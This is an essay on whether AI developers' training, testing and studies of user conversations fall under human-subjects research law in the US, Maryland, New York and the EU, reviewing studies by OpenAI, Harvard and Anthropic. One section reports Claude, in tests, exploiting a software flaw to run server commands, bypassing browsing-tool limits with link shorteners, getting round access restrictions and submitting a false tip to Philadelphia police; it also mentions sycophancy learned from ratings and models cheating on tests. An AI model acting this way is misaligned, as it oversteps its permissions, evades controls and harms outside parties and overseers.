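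Metcalf and Crawford (2017) argue that the distinction between research and practice doesn't transfer cleanly from biomedicine to data science. That seems right for AI, where the answers are least certain when a developer is both improving a product and learning about people. In the last column below, "whoever pays" means the answer would be the same with or without federal funding.

| Activity | Systematic investigation? | Aimed at generalizable knowledge? | About people? | Covered by US research rules? |
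|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on scraped text | Partly | Disputed | Sometimes | No, whoever pays |
| Training on paid raters' judgments | Partly | Disputed | Depends on what they judge | Usually not, whoever pays |
| Training on users' chats | Partly | Disputed | Yes, if the developer can tell whose they are | Possibly with federal money; otherwise perhaps in Maryland |
| A/B tests of model versions | Yes | Depends on the question | Usually | Possibly with federal money; otherwise perhaps in Maryland |
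| General release | Not by itself | Usually not | Not by itself | No, whoever pays, unless the release is part of a study |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Usually not | Often | Usually not, whoever pays |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | Often | Usually not | Usually not, whoever pays |

### Text, ratings and chats

Training a model is mostly manufacturing. But developers also test training methods on smaller models and compare the results before starting an expensive run, which is systematic investigation. This is why the first three rows have "partly".

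In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped (copied automatically from websites). A great deal of this text is about living people. Most of it isn't private in the Common Rule's sense, because whoever wrote a news article or a public forum post expected strangers to read it. A stolen medical record posted online is private, because the patient reasonably expected the details to stay with the doctor. But the rule exempts secondary research on private information that is publicly available, so even federally funded pretraining on such text would normally need no review.

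The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society anticipated this gap in its letter on the 2015 draft. The draft used "public" to describe who can access a dataset and "private" to describe what people reasonably expect about the information in it, so the same dataset can be both. The Council thought such datasets were among the most interesting to researchers and arguably the riskiest for the people in them, because anyone can now combine one dataset with others. A language model makes this even easier, since a user can ask it to gather the information it has about a named person. Some members nevertheless wanted most data science outside medicine to stay out of the Common Rule, because they thought the rule's assumptions about how science works fit it badly.

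After pretraining, developers pay people to compare the model's answers, and train the model to write more like the answers they prefer. Whether a rating is information about the rater depends on the task. A programmer who checks whether code runs is giving information about the code, while someone who says which of two condolence letters is more comforting is revealing a personal taste, which the developer hopes many other people share. Even a rating of code can later become information about the rater. If a researcher compares how raters in two countries judged the same answers, the study is about the raters, even though nobody intended that when the raters did the work.

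Federal funding would seldom change much here, because surveys and harmless tasks for consenting adults are usually exempt. But a job that has raters read descriptions of abuse all day probably wouldn't qualify as a benign intervention, since many people would find it offensive and it may do lasting harm. Employment law protects these workers more directly than research law does, though it doesn't require an outside committee to review the task first.

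Users' chats come closest of the three to making people human subjects. A person who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage or a debt is supplying private information for their own purposes, and the developer often knows whose account it came from. That makes the person a human subject if the developer uses the chat in research. Removing account names helps, but the developer may still be able to identify people who mention their employer, town or rare disease. Whether training a model on these chats counts as research depends on whether the company is seeking generalizable knowledge.

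### Are a model's parameters knowledge?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, that the release was research on human subjects. OpenAI was collecting detailed personal data from more than 100 million people through their use of its system. He thought the goal was generalizable knowledge: the model's parameters, insights into machine learning, and insights into how people use such systems. An academic gathering generalizable information about the behavior of even 10 people would need an IRB's approval, but OpenAI had no comparable review. Its long document on GPT-4's risks didn't seem to mention the issue.

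Miller also thought that accepting the terms of service was nothing like informed consent, because an honest form would have warned users that their data could help build systems that might make their jobs obsolete, produce propaganda or even endanger the human species. Users who refused to sign would have faced these risks anyway, as would everyone else. Consent forms normally describe what might happen to subjects because they take part, so this objection is really to developing the technology, and an individual's consent could not resolve it.

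The most original part of the argument is the claim that a model's parameters are generalizable knowledge. Parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. Medicine routinely treats a list of numbers as knowledge. Researchers follow thousands of people for years, record their blood pressure, cholesterol and heart attacks, and then fit a formula that predicts new patients' risk of a heart attack. The formula's handful of parameters is plainly generalizable knowledge. A language model's parameters also come from data about people and also work on new cases, which engineers call "generalizing".

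But engineers say a model "generalizes" when it performs well on inputs it wasn't trained on. The regulation concerns what an investigation is designed to find out, and the Belmont Report's examples of generalizable knowledge are theories, principles and statements of relationships. The heart formula states a relationship. A doctor can read how much each risk factor adds, and another team can show that the figure is wrong. Nobody can read a language model's parameters that way, although researchers who study models' internals can recover some of what the parameters encode.

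A model's parameters alone don't make training it research. They are more like a surgeon's skill than like the heart formula. Surgeons apply what they learned on earlier patients to later ones, but a hospital that trains surgeons isn't doing research on those patients. If transferable skill were enough, a spam filter or a phone keyboard that adapts to its users would also be a study of human subjects.

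Miller's other two items are harder to dismiss, because developers do learn general things about machine learning and about people. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings, the result suggested that people will approve of flattery that does them no good, which any other developer would want to know. But an activity isn't research just because someone learns something general from it. OpenAI had set out to improve ChatGPT, and learned this about people because the update went wrong.

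The situation is different if a company plans a release partly to find out such things, since any element of research is supposed to trigger review. A reviewer would have to look at what the company wrote beforehand, as OHRP did with the Hopkins grant application. A launch plan to look for bugs suggests product improvement, while a plan to study how chatbots affect people's thinking or friendships suggests research, even if both plans collect the same data.

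### Facts about the model and facts about its users

A developer can reply to Miller that it wants information about its model. An engineer who sees that the model gave a user the wrong tax deadline learns something about the model, and the user's identity hardly matters. The Common Rule's wording supports this reply, because it defines a human subject as a living person *about whom* an investigator obtains information. A researcher who phones a shop to ask its opening hours, for example, talks to a living person but learns only about the shop.

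This reply works well for most safety evaluations, in which staff or automated programs give the model dangerous requests and record what it does. The findings may be general, such as that certain kinds of model tend to cheat on tests, but they aren't about a person. The reply fails when the evaluation recruits people. A trial that gives some volunteers a chatbot and others a search engine, and compares how well the two groups do a laboratory task, is research on human subjects by any reading.

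The argument that a developer is studying only its model also fails for most A/B tests. Patients in a drug trial are human subjects even though the company is trying to learn about its drug, because it does so by measuring what happens to them. An AI developer that compares two versions of a model by how long people keep chatting, or which answers they like, is likewise measuring people. It can say it is studying only the model if it could get the same result without recording anything about users. It could check a model's arithmetic that way, but it couldn't find out whether a conversation left a user less lonely.

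Whether an A/B test about people is research therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer. Suppose a company gives half its users a faster model to see whether they will accept slightly worse answers. This test probably doesn't fit the definition, because the company wants to know which version to sell, and the answer may be out of date by the next release. If the company instead gives half its users a warmer, chattier model to find out whether warm chatbots make people see less of their friends, the test does fit the definition. The company may use that answer in its product too, but the question is about people in general.

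General release is easier to classify when separated from the studies around it. In the checklist case, OHRP asked whether a hospital had started the program for a research purpose. A company that releases a model to sell it can answer no. If it delayed the release in some countries for three months to compare them with the others, the release would become part of the study, as the checklist did in hospitals that agreed to delay their start.

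Monitoring usually checks the company's own product, for example by looking for users running scams or a sudden rise in wrong answers. Such checks don't aim to produce generalizable knowledge, but that can change when analysts use the same records to study people.

Work counts as research on human subjects only if it is designed to produce general knowledge and also gathers information about people. Safety evaluations and experiments with training methods often produce general knowledge about models rather than people, while A/B tests and monitoring produce plenty of information about people, mostly to improve one product. A company can therefore greatly affect the public without meeting the definition.

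### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The words "about whom" matter most when an investigation reaches people the investigator never meant to study. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several such cases. In tests and internal work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

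One case involved a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On July 18, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Claude filled in the site's tip form and indicated it might have information about one of the killings. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). The police, who hadn't known about the tip, then found it in their records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

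This work was arguably research, because it was organized and what Anthropic learned about how AI agents behave may well hold for other models. Even if it was, it is hard to find a human subject. The murder victim doesn't qualify, because the rule covers only living people. Anthropic learned nothing about the victim's family. Whoever handles the tips might count as someone the company interacted with, since a form is a kind of communication. But Anthropic found out that Claude would submit the form and obtained no information about that person.

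If Anthropic had sent the same false tip to see how quickly detectives would spot it, the detectives would have been research subjects, and the company would have needed a good reason for deceiving them. The Common Rule distinguishes the two cases by what the investigator wanted to know, even though the text on the form and the possible waste of police time would have been the same. The police department's complaint that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators" applies equally to both.

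The cybersecurity incidents are harder to classify. In one, a model reached an individual's personal information on a real computer system. If the test's logs kept that information and staff then analyzed the logs as part of a study, the company obtained and used identifiable private information in research. Read literally, the definition would make that person a human subject, although nobody had wanted the information. A reviewer might prefer to call it a data breach. The person may be better described as a bystander, like someone who catches a weakened virus from a volunteer in a vaccine trial. The Common Rule mainly protects subjects and covers bystanders far less.

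### What changes if the government pays

*There Oughta Be a Law* (2021) separates several things people might mean when they say that the Common Rule "applies". An activity can fit the rule's definitions without anyone having a legal duty to follow the rule. The paper's example is health research on mobile phones, but the point is just as useful for AI.

Pretraining on public text, an ordinary release and most safety evaluations would not need review even if a federal agency paid for them, because they don't meet the definitions or are exempt. Training on identifiable chats is a closer case, and depends on how one answers Miller. An A/B test that asks a general question about people meets the definitions. A university that ran it with a federal grant would have to send it to an IRB, which might waive consent if the risk was minimal. A company that runs the same test on the same people with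 its own money has no such duty under the Common Rule, and the funding is the only reason for the difference.

A federal research grant brings the funded project under the rule, but the company's other work stays outside unless the company has agreed to include it. Miller therefore went too far in suggesting that OpenAI might be violating the rule if it had ever received federal research money. Selling chatbot subscriptions to a government department doesn't count as receiving research support. Miller also worried about whether OpenAI protected users' medical details as the federal medical privacy rule requires. That rule mainly binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't protect someone who describes a rash to an ordinary consumer chatbot.

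Institutions can choose to go further. The University of Maryland Eastern Shore applies the same protections to all research its IRB oversees, whoever funds it, and an AI company could adopt the same policy. Journals can also require these protections as a condition of publication, as PNAS does, but a company can avoid that requirement by not submitting a paper.

*The Facebook study and the Common Rule* reports that President Clinton and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which examined Cold War studies, both called on moral grounds for the rules to cover more research. The prevailing view has been that covering all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, especially since most of the additional studies would resemble surveys and carry little risk. That view was reasonable for market research, but it is less convincing for a product that hundreds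 of millions of people consult about their health and their marriages, although most tests of such a product are harmless too.

Unequal coverage also lets regulated researchers avoid the rules. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, describes how a university can hand enough of a study to an unregulated company that no IRB has to review it and nobody has to ask for consent. He calls this "IRB laundering" and considered it the most pressing problem the Facebook study had raised, because it could undermine the rules universities already follow. Mollen describes a variant in which a company collects data that a university couldn't have collected without consent, and academics use the data once it is public. A university that works with an AI developer could do either.

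### State laws that cover private research

Maryland closed the funding gap in 2002. Its statute requires anyone who does research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, and it covers "all research using a human subject" (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). The Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained in a letter to the governor that the statute applies even to research that isn't federally conducted, supported or regulated, but keeps the federal exemptions. The Attorney General added that someone other than the investigator should decide whether a study is exempt, so a product team in Maryland couldn't simply exempt its own experiment.

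The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research. But according to Justia's *Maryland Health*, the office may not duplicate a federal investigation, or go to court if a federal agency has decided that no investigation is warranted.

In 2014 James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, tried to use this statute against Facebook and OkCupid. In a letter to Douglas Gansler, then the attorney general, they argued that both companies had broken the law by experimenting on users without describing the experiments, disclosing the risks or letting them opt out. They asked for a court order against further experiments without informed consent, MediaPost reported. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*. No court appears to have ruled on the professors'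 reading of the statute.

Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argues against it. Facebook's lawyer had repeatedly called the experiment "research" in a letter to Grimmelmann, but a company's use of the word doesn't settle what the regulation means. Facebook wanted to improve its service, and only later shared some of the results. If this was illegal, so is a blog rotating its headlines to see which gets the most clicks, or a stall asking passersby to choose between Coke and Pepsi.

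Techdirt is right about the headlines. Maryland adopted the federal definition of research, so a test that isn't designed to produce generalizable knowledge is as lawful there as anywhere. The soft drinks are a worse example. The Common Rule specifically exempts certain taste tests and studies of whether consumers accept a food, which suggests that product research can meet the definition.

Facebook's case is also weaker than Techdirt makes it out to be. Two academics helped design the experiment, and it tested a theory about whether emotions spread between people without face-to-face contact, so it seems to have had a research purpose as well as a business one. OkCupid has a better defense, since it was mainly checking whether its matching formula worked.

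By the same reasoning, the Maryland law would not cover most A/B tests of AI models, but it would cover a test of whether chatbots make people lonelier. Its application would also depend on where the research took place. The attorney general's office has described the statute as covering research "conducted in Maryland", and a company in San Francisco could argue that it conducts its experiments in California, even if some of the users live in Baltimore. In their case against Facebook, Grimmelmann and Henry assumed that having subjects in Maryland was enough. If they were right, Maryland's law could in practice set the rules for a national service, because a company would find it awkward to exclude every user in the state.

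New York's law is narrower. Article 24-A of its Public Health Law requires written consent and a review committee for both public and private research, but only if the research involves "physical or psychological intervention by the researcher upon the body of the subject". A conversation with a chatbot might be a psychological intervention, but it is hard to see how it acts upon the body, so the law probably doesn't apply to ordinary tests of AI models. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a consent law that also binds private researchers, but it covers only medical experiments.

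### Europe regulates the test by its risk

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and how much harm they could do, regardless of who pays for them. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore run benchmarks internally without following the Act, though data protection law still applies to any personal information it uses.

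Articles 60 and 61 govern real-world tests of certain high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox (a testing program supervised by a public authority). High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit. Before the test, the company must register it in an EU database and get the national market surveillance authority to approve a test plan. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan is approved automatically unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

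Participants must give informed consent after learning the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Law enforcement has a limited exception where asking for consent would defeat the test. Mollen sees a further advantage in the approval step, which lets a government influence what companies study and check that the public benefits.

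These rules would not have covered the A/B test OpenAI ran before its GPT-4o update, because wide use alone doesn't make a general chatbot a high-risk system. They would cover a trial in which a school used the same model to grade its pupils. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 separately requires developers to evaluate the model, look for ways to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone's consent. The testing rules also wouldn't help someone in the position of the Philadelphia police, because the Act defines a test subject as a person who participates in the test.

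Some of the Act's deadlines have changed since it became law in 2024. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation postponed the main requirements for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and took effect on August 2, 2026. Provisions that widen access to real-world testing began to apply the same day (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*).

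The new timetable produces a European version of Smithells's complaint. Going by these dates, a company that wants to test a hiring tool on real applicants during 2027 needs an approved plan and each applicant's consent. A company that sells the tool without a trial needs neither, and until December it doesn't have to meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. After that, the difference will be easier to defend, because the seller will have to show that the tool has passed checks on its data, risks and human oversight that an unfinished tool can't yet pass. Even then, the applicants it rejects won't have had a chance to opt out of its use.

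## Do AI developers' studies of user conversations get ethics review?

A US company that studies its users with its own money usually has no legal duty to ask an ethics board first, but it can choose to. OpenAI did so for half of a 2025 project with researchers at the MIT Media Lab on how people use ChatGPT emotionally. An institutional review board (IRB) approved that half, a trial with paid volunteers. The other half analyzed conversations of people already using ChatGPT, and the researchers reported no ethics review for it.

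### OpenAI and MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports both halves. The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and received $100 for finishing. They were randomly assigned to nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of ChatGPT with one of three kinds of daily task. The versions were text only, a lively, engaging voice, and a more distant, professional voice. The tasks were to discuss personal subjects, practical subjects such as budgeting, or whatever the participant liked. WCG IRB, an outside review board, approved the trial, and participants gave explicit informed consent to the analysis of their individual data.

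On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialized less with other people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialized less. Neither result establishes ChatGPT's effect on people, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. People who started out less sociable tended to talk longer. More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, and they may have differed from those who did. The randomized comparison of voice and text is more informative, but its results were mixed. For the same amount of use, people with either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people with text, but long use of the professional voice was associated with less socializing.

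The other half was an on-platform study, meaning a developer's analysis of people already using its product. Software ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months, and 4,076 people answered a pop-up survey. Most of the heavy users rarely showed emotional cues, but a small number did in more than half of their conversations. Most people's behavior changed little over time, though a few showed more emotional cues and others fewer.

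The survey was voluntary, but the paper's appendix on privacy mentions neither an ethics board nor consent for the analysis of conversations. It relies on OpenAI's data usage policy and on automation, which meant that no staff member read the conversations. Facebook had also relied on its data policy for its News Feed experiment.

Phang and colleagues gave an ethical reason for running a separate trial. They thought that OpenAI should tell ChatGPT's users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and include only those who choose to join. The on-platform study was consistent with this principle because it didn't change anybody's chatbot. It also couldn't have made anyone more dependent, whereas the trial's engaging voice might have, so it made sense to be stricter about the trial. But the principle covers only experiments. Volunteers in the trial had agreed to let researchers analyze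 their conversations, while heavy users on the platform may not have known that anyone was looking for signs of dependence, even though the software attached its labels to their user IDs so that researchers could track daily changes.

### A study that went to Harvard's board

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and purpose. Several of them worked for OpenAI, and one, the economist David Deming, was at Harvard. Harvard's IRB approved the study, according to the acknowledgments, which include an approval number but no details of what the board examined or whether it waived consent.

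HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* summarizes the method. The researchers took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, removed personal details, and had language models label the messages. No researcher saw what users had written. To study users' jobs and demographics, the team used a "data clean room", in which an outside company held the data and the researchers could run only approved queries that returned totals. The team found that non-work messages grew from 53% of use to more than 70%. About 11% of messages mainly expressed feelings or were part of role-play.

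Harvard's approval shows that a university board can review a study of a company's chat logs even when nobody reads the logs. It also makes the pattern of review look arbitrary. A study that looks for loneliness and dependence in individual users has a stronger case for review than one that mostly sorts messages by topic, yet only the topic study reports a board's review.

Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also gave their age and gender. Conversations in which people added something personal to a request had grown to a fifth or more of use. These users knew they were sharing their chats, but people who donate may be unusual, and some may withhold the conversations they would least like a stranger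 to read.

### Anthropic's studies and its pilot with outsiders

Anthropic studies its users with a tool called Anthropic Insights, which it introduced in 2024 as Clio. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. The software groups similar answers into clusters, drops any cluster with too few people in it, and has Claude write a short description of each remaining cluster. Researchers see the descriptions and the numbers, but not the conversations.

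Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's tool Clio to analyze one million conversations and found, for example, that people writing in Japanese were more likely than usual to ask about elder care. They justified the study by citing Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company analyze aggregated and anonymized use. They also discussed the ethical risks in detail and included feedback from civil society experts. Anthropic has another tool, Anthropic Interviewer, with which Claude interviews people who have agreed to take part and so at least know they are being studied.

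In August, Anthropic (2026) announced the results of a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude users. A Stanford lab asked what work people bring to Claude and who stays in charge of that work. An Oxford lab is studying how people feel while they use Claude. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time Claude saves programmers. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations.

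Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the checks. Staff helped the groups word their questions and ran a trial on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic assessed the proposals for legal risk, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions. After the software ran on Claude conversations, staff read every cluster description before sharing it. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters, including some that described how users had gotten around Claude's safeguards. The groups were free to publish whatever they found, subject to contracts that let Anthropic review their papers on only four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy.

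The appendix doesn't mention an ethics board. The Stanford team's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), doesn't report ethics approval in its main text or acknowledgments either. The Oxford and METR papers were still unfinished in August.

METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. That is a form of consent, but by giving it they didn't agree to be in a study of programmers' productivity.

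| Study | Data | Consent | Reviewer | What was reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, trial | 981 people who finished, and their 31,857 conversations | Explicit and informed | WCG IRB | The trial |
| Phang and colleagues, on-platform study | More than 3 million conversations | None reported, though the survey was voluntary | No review reported | None reported |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million conversations | Not mentioned with the approval | Harvard's IRB | The study |
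| Tamkin and colleagues | One million conversations | Privacy policy | Anthropic, with feedback from civil society experts | Privacy, possible misuse and users' trust, among other things |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | About 250,000 conversations for each of three groups | METR's sample had opted in to model improvement; otherwise none reported | Anthropic's staff and a privacy lab at Imperial College London; no ethics review reported | Privacy, legal risk, misuse and accuracy |

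### Does it matter that nobody reads the conversations?

Software can process a user's account of a miscarriage and record only the word "health". Whether this counts as research on a human subject depends on what the investigators keep. The Common Rule applies to an investigator who obtains identifiable private information or "uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" it. The definition doesn't require a person to read the information.

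OpenAI's on-platform study seems to fit this definition. When the software labeled a user ID "potentially dependent", for example, it generated new private information about somebody OpenAI could probably identify. The exemption for secondary research wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI kept the IDs and sent some of the same users a survey. If a federal grant had paid for the study, an IRB would have had to review it, though a single reviewer might have approved it and waived consent.

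Stanford's researchers, by contrast, received 891 clusters, each with a description and a count, and nothing about any individual. By the reasoning OHRP applied in 2008 to Hopkins's analysis of infection totals, the Stanford study was research, but Stanford itself had no human subjects, so the team may have been right not to ask for approval.

The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals were adopting the checklist to improve care, whereas Anthropic ran its software on these conversations to answer Stanford's questions. Anthropic, which generally has no federal duty to get ethics review, handled the private material, and Stanford, which has an IRB, handled none of it. They divided the work to protect users, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to avoid review. But the result resembles Grimmelmann's "IRB laundering", because the split probably meant that no board had a duty to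 see the study.

Aggregation seems to have protected people's identities. Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They couldn't identify anyone, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to require many more users per cluster in future studies. The audit covered only what the company released, not how it handles the conversations.

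### What privacy review leaves out

A privacy reviewer asks whether anyone could use a study to learn something about a particular person. An ethics board asks that too, but it is also supposed to ask whether the study is worth doing, whether the people in it should have a say, and who bears the risks. If a company studies loneliness on its own platform, a board might ask what the company will do if its labels suggest that a user is getting worse. That isn't a question about privacy, and the strictest privacy rules would make it harder to help the user.

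Anthropic's privacy standard guards against someone linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person or small group, or discovering an organization's secrets. It explicitly doesn't count conclusions about large groups as a privacy harm. In the appendix, Anthropic suggests dealing with concerns about groups in "study design and approval", but doesn't name anyone responsible for this. It says research staff gave technical help with the questions, and the legal and privacy teams checked for legal and privacy problems.

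This is a sensible definition of privacy, since nobody could study how people use AI if every general finding counted as a violation. But general findings can still hurt people. The method that linked Japanese conversations with elder care could also link some language with drug use or marital violence, which might stigmatize everyone who speaks it even if no individual could be identified.

In a milder example from the Stanford study, Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries using an index of how ready their governments are for AI. Users in high-scoring countries more often asked Claude to help them understand something, while users in low-scoring countries more often used its output directly. Shao and colleagues suggest that people in less prepared places may come to experience AI as a substitute for judgment. The evidence for this is thin because the index measures governments rather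 than users, there are only 19 data points, and the correlation between a low score and direct use barely reached statistical significance. A privacy audit would rightly pass this comparison. An ethics reviewer could have asked whether the data supported a claim about whole countries, and whether anyone from the low-scoring countries had commented on it. Not every IRB would ask, because under the Common Rule, boards are supposed to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

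Accuracy is an ethical matter too, because a study that produces wrong answers uses people's private conversations for nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these mistakes are hard to catch when privacy protections keep anyone from reading the originals. It removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected this had happened. It also warned its partners that Claude tends to make things sound worse than they are. For instance, Claude may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic has published accuracy figures for questions about a conversation's topic, but not for questions about how a user felt, which is what the Oxford lab is studying.

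The Stanford team tested each of its questions on ten WildChat conversations. At first Claude's answers matched the researchers' only 56% of the time, so the researchers reworded the questions until the answers matched on all ten. Agreement on those ten is weak evidence that the final wording worked on the 249,834 conversations that followed. The researchers also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, mainly to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They acknowledge that they couldn't check any labels against the Claude conversations.

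A company can also make mistakes when it summarizes the results. Shao and colleagues at Stanford found that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved consequential or high-stakes work, such as drafting a contract. In its announcement, Anthropic reported this as "over half of Claude conversations". But 34% of all conversations had no task to assess, so the correct figure is about 37%. Anthropic had no obvious reason to inflate the number. Readers can find the error only because the Stanford team published its own paper.

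A board might also ask where the results go. When a study finds evidence of people breaking Anthropic's rules, the company shares the aggregated data with its Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse. Tamkin and colleagues describe using Clio to find and ban a network of accounts producing spam. Few people would object to that, but a research tool that also helps enforce rules raises a worry similar to one Campbell and Cecil described in the 1970s, that what people tell researchers might reach prosecutors. Aggregation makes the worry less serious, because a total doesn't link a violation to a particular person.

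### How often AI papers report review

Many AI papers don't mention ethics review, whether or not a company wrote them. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, had a language model read every paper from recent meetings of two major AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. About 9% of the papers had collected original data from people. The table gives the share of those papers that reported each practice:

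| Practice reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

McKee, who worked at Google DeepMind, called this an exploratory assessment. The language model may have mislabeled some papers, and some researchers may have gotten approval without mentioning it. But labeling mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the conferences. One possible reason is that NeurIPS has had authors complete an ethics checklist since 2021.

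The current NeurIPS checklist uses a single question to cover whether a paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or its equivalent, so "yes" can mean different things. For *MemArena* (2026), a test of AI memory assistants, three unpaid volunteers graded a model's answers. The paper answers "yes" and then explains that the researchers hadn't sought IRB review. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which paid people £9 an hour to score advice from language models, also answers "yes". Its explanation describes a consent form and the right to withdraw but doesn't mention a review board. Both studies were probably harmless, but anyone who counted the "yes" answers would overestimate how often a board had approved the work.

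Newer counts measure slightly different things. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of surveys in AI research, found 20 papers that mentioned neither ethics approval nor informed consent. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and Albertelli, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 and found that descriptions of the people who label data had improved but still varied in quality. The problem extends beyond AI to data visualization, where *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) checked papers from 2024 and 2025 for statements of ethics approval. Its title conveys alarm at the results.

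These counts mostly concern studies that recruit people. Researchers who analyze chat logs can tell NeurIPS that the question doesn't apply if they believe their study has no human subjects. A company that publishes a study on its own website doesn't have to answer a conference's questions.

### Can a company review its own studies?

Developers can argue that on-platform studies do a lot of good at very little risk. The software that analyzes the conversations doesn't change users' experience, and the results are mostly totals. OpenAI told the public that a small group of people have emotionally charged conversations with ChatGPT much of the time, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. Public datasets such as WildChat come disproportionately from casual and creative use.

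Asking everyone for consent would also distort the results. People who talk to a chatbot about an affair or an addiction may be the least likely to agree, and leaving them out would make such conversations look rarer than they are. University researchers can reuse de-identified records without consent for similar reasons, and it would be odd to hold a company that takes the same care to a stricter standard.

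But users do seem to care about being asked. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health advice and 26.7% for mental health support. Whether users had consented affected how appropriate respondents found a use of chatbot conversations and how much it concerned them, so removing names isn't enough to satisfy them. A company could address part of this concern without asking for consent each time by listing its current studies where users will see them, as Faden and colleagues proposed for hospitals, and letting people opt out.

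The more serious objection is that the company decides what to study. A firm that reviews its own work can protect privacy carefully and still never ask whether its product is making people lonelier. Anthropic's pilot partly addresses this by letting outsiders choose the questions. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and kept the final decision about which results to share. It told the groups why it removed some results, and it published the rest. This is more open than most companies are, but it depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill.

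McKee thinks reviewers should be independent of the research team and have no financial interest in the result. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review program since 2013, and Google DeepMind set up a review committee in 2019. An in-house committee can know the technology better than a university board does, and it can stop a careless study. But if its members own shares in the company, they don't meet McKee's standard.

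Outside review can be quick and respect users' privacy. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff examined the pilot's questions before the software ran, and an independent reviewer could have read the same documents at the same time without seeing any conversations. The pilot began in February and its first public results came out in August, so a short review would have added little delay.

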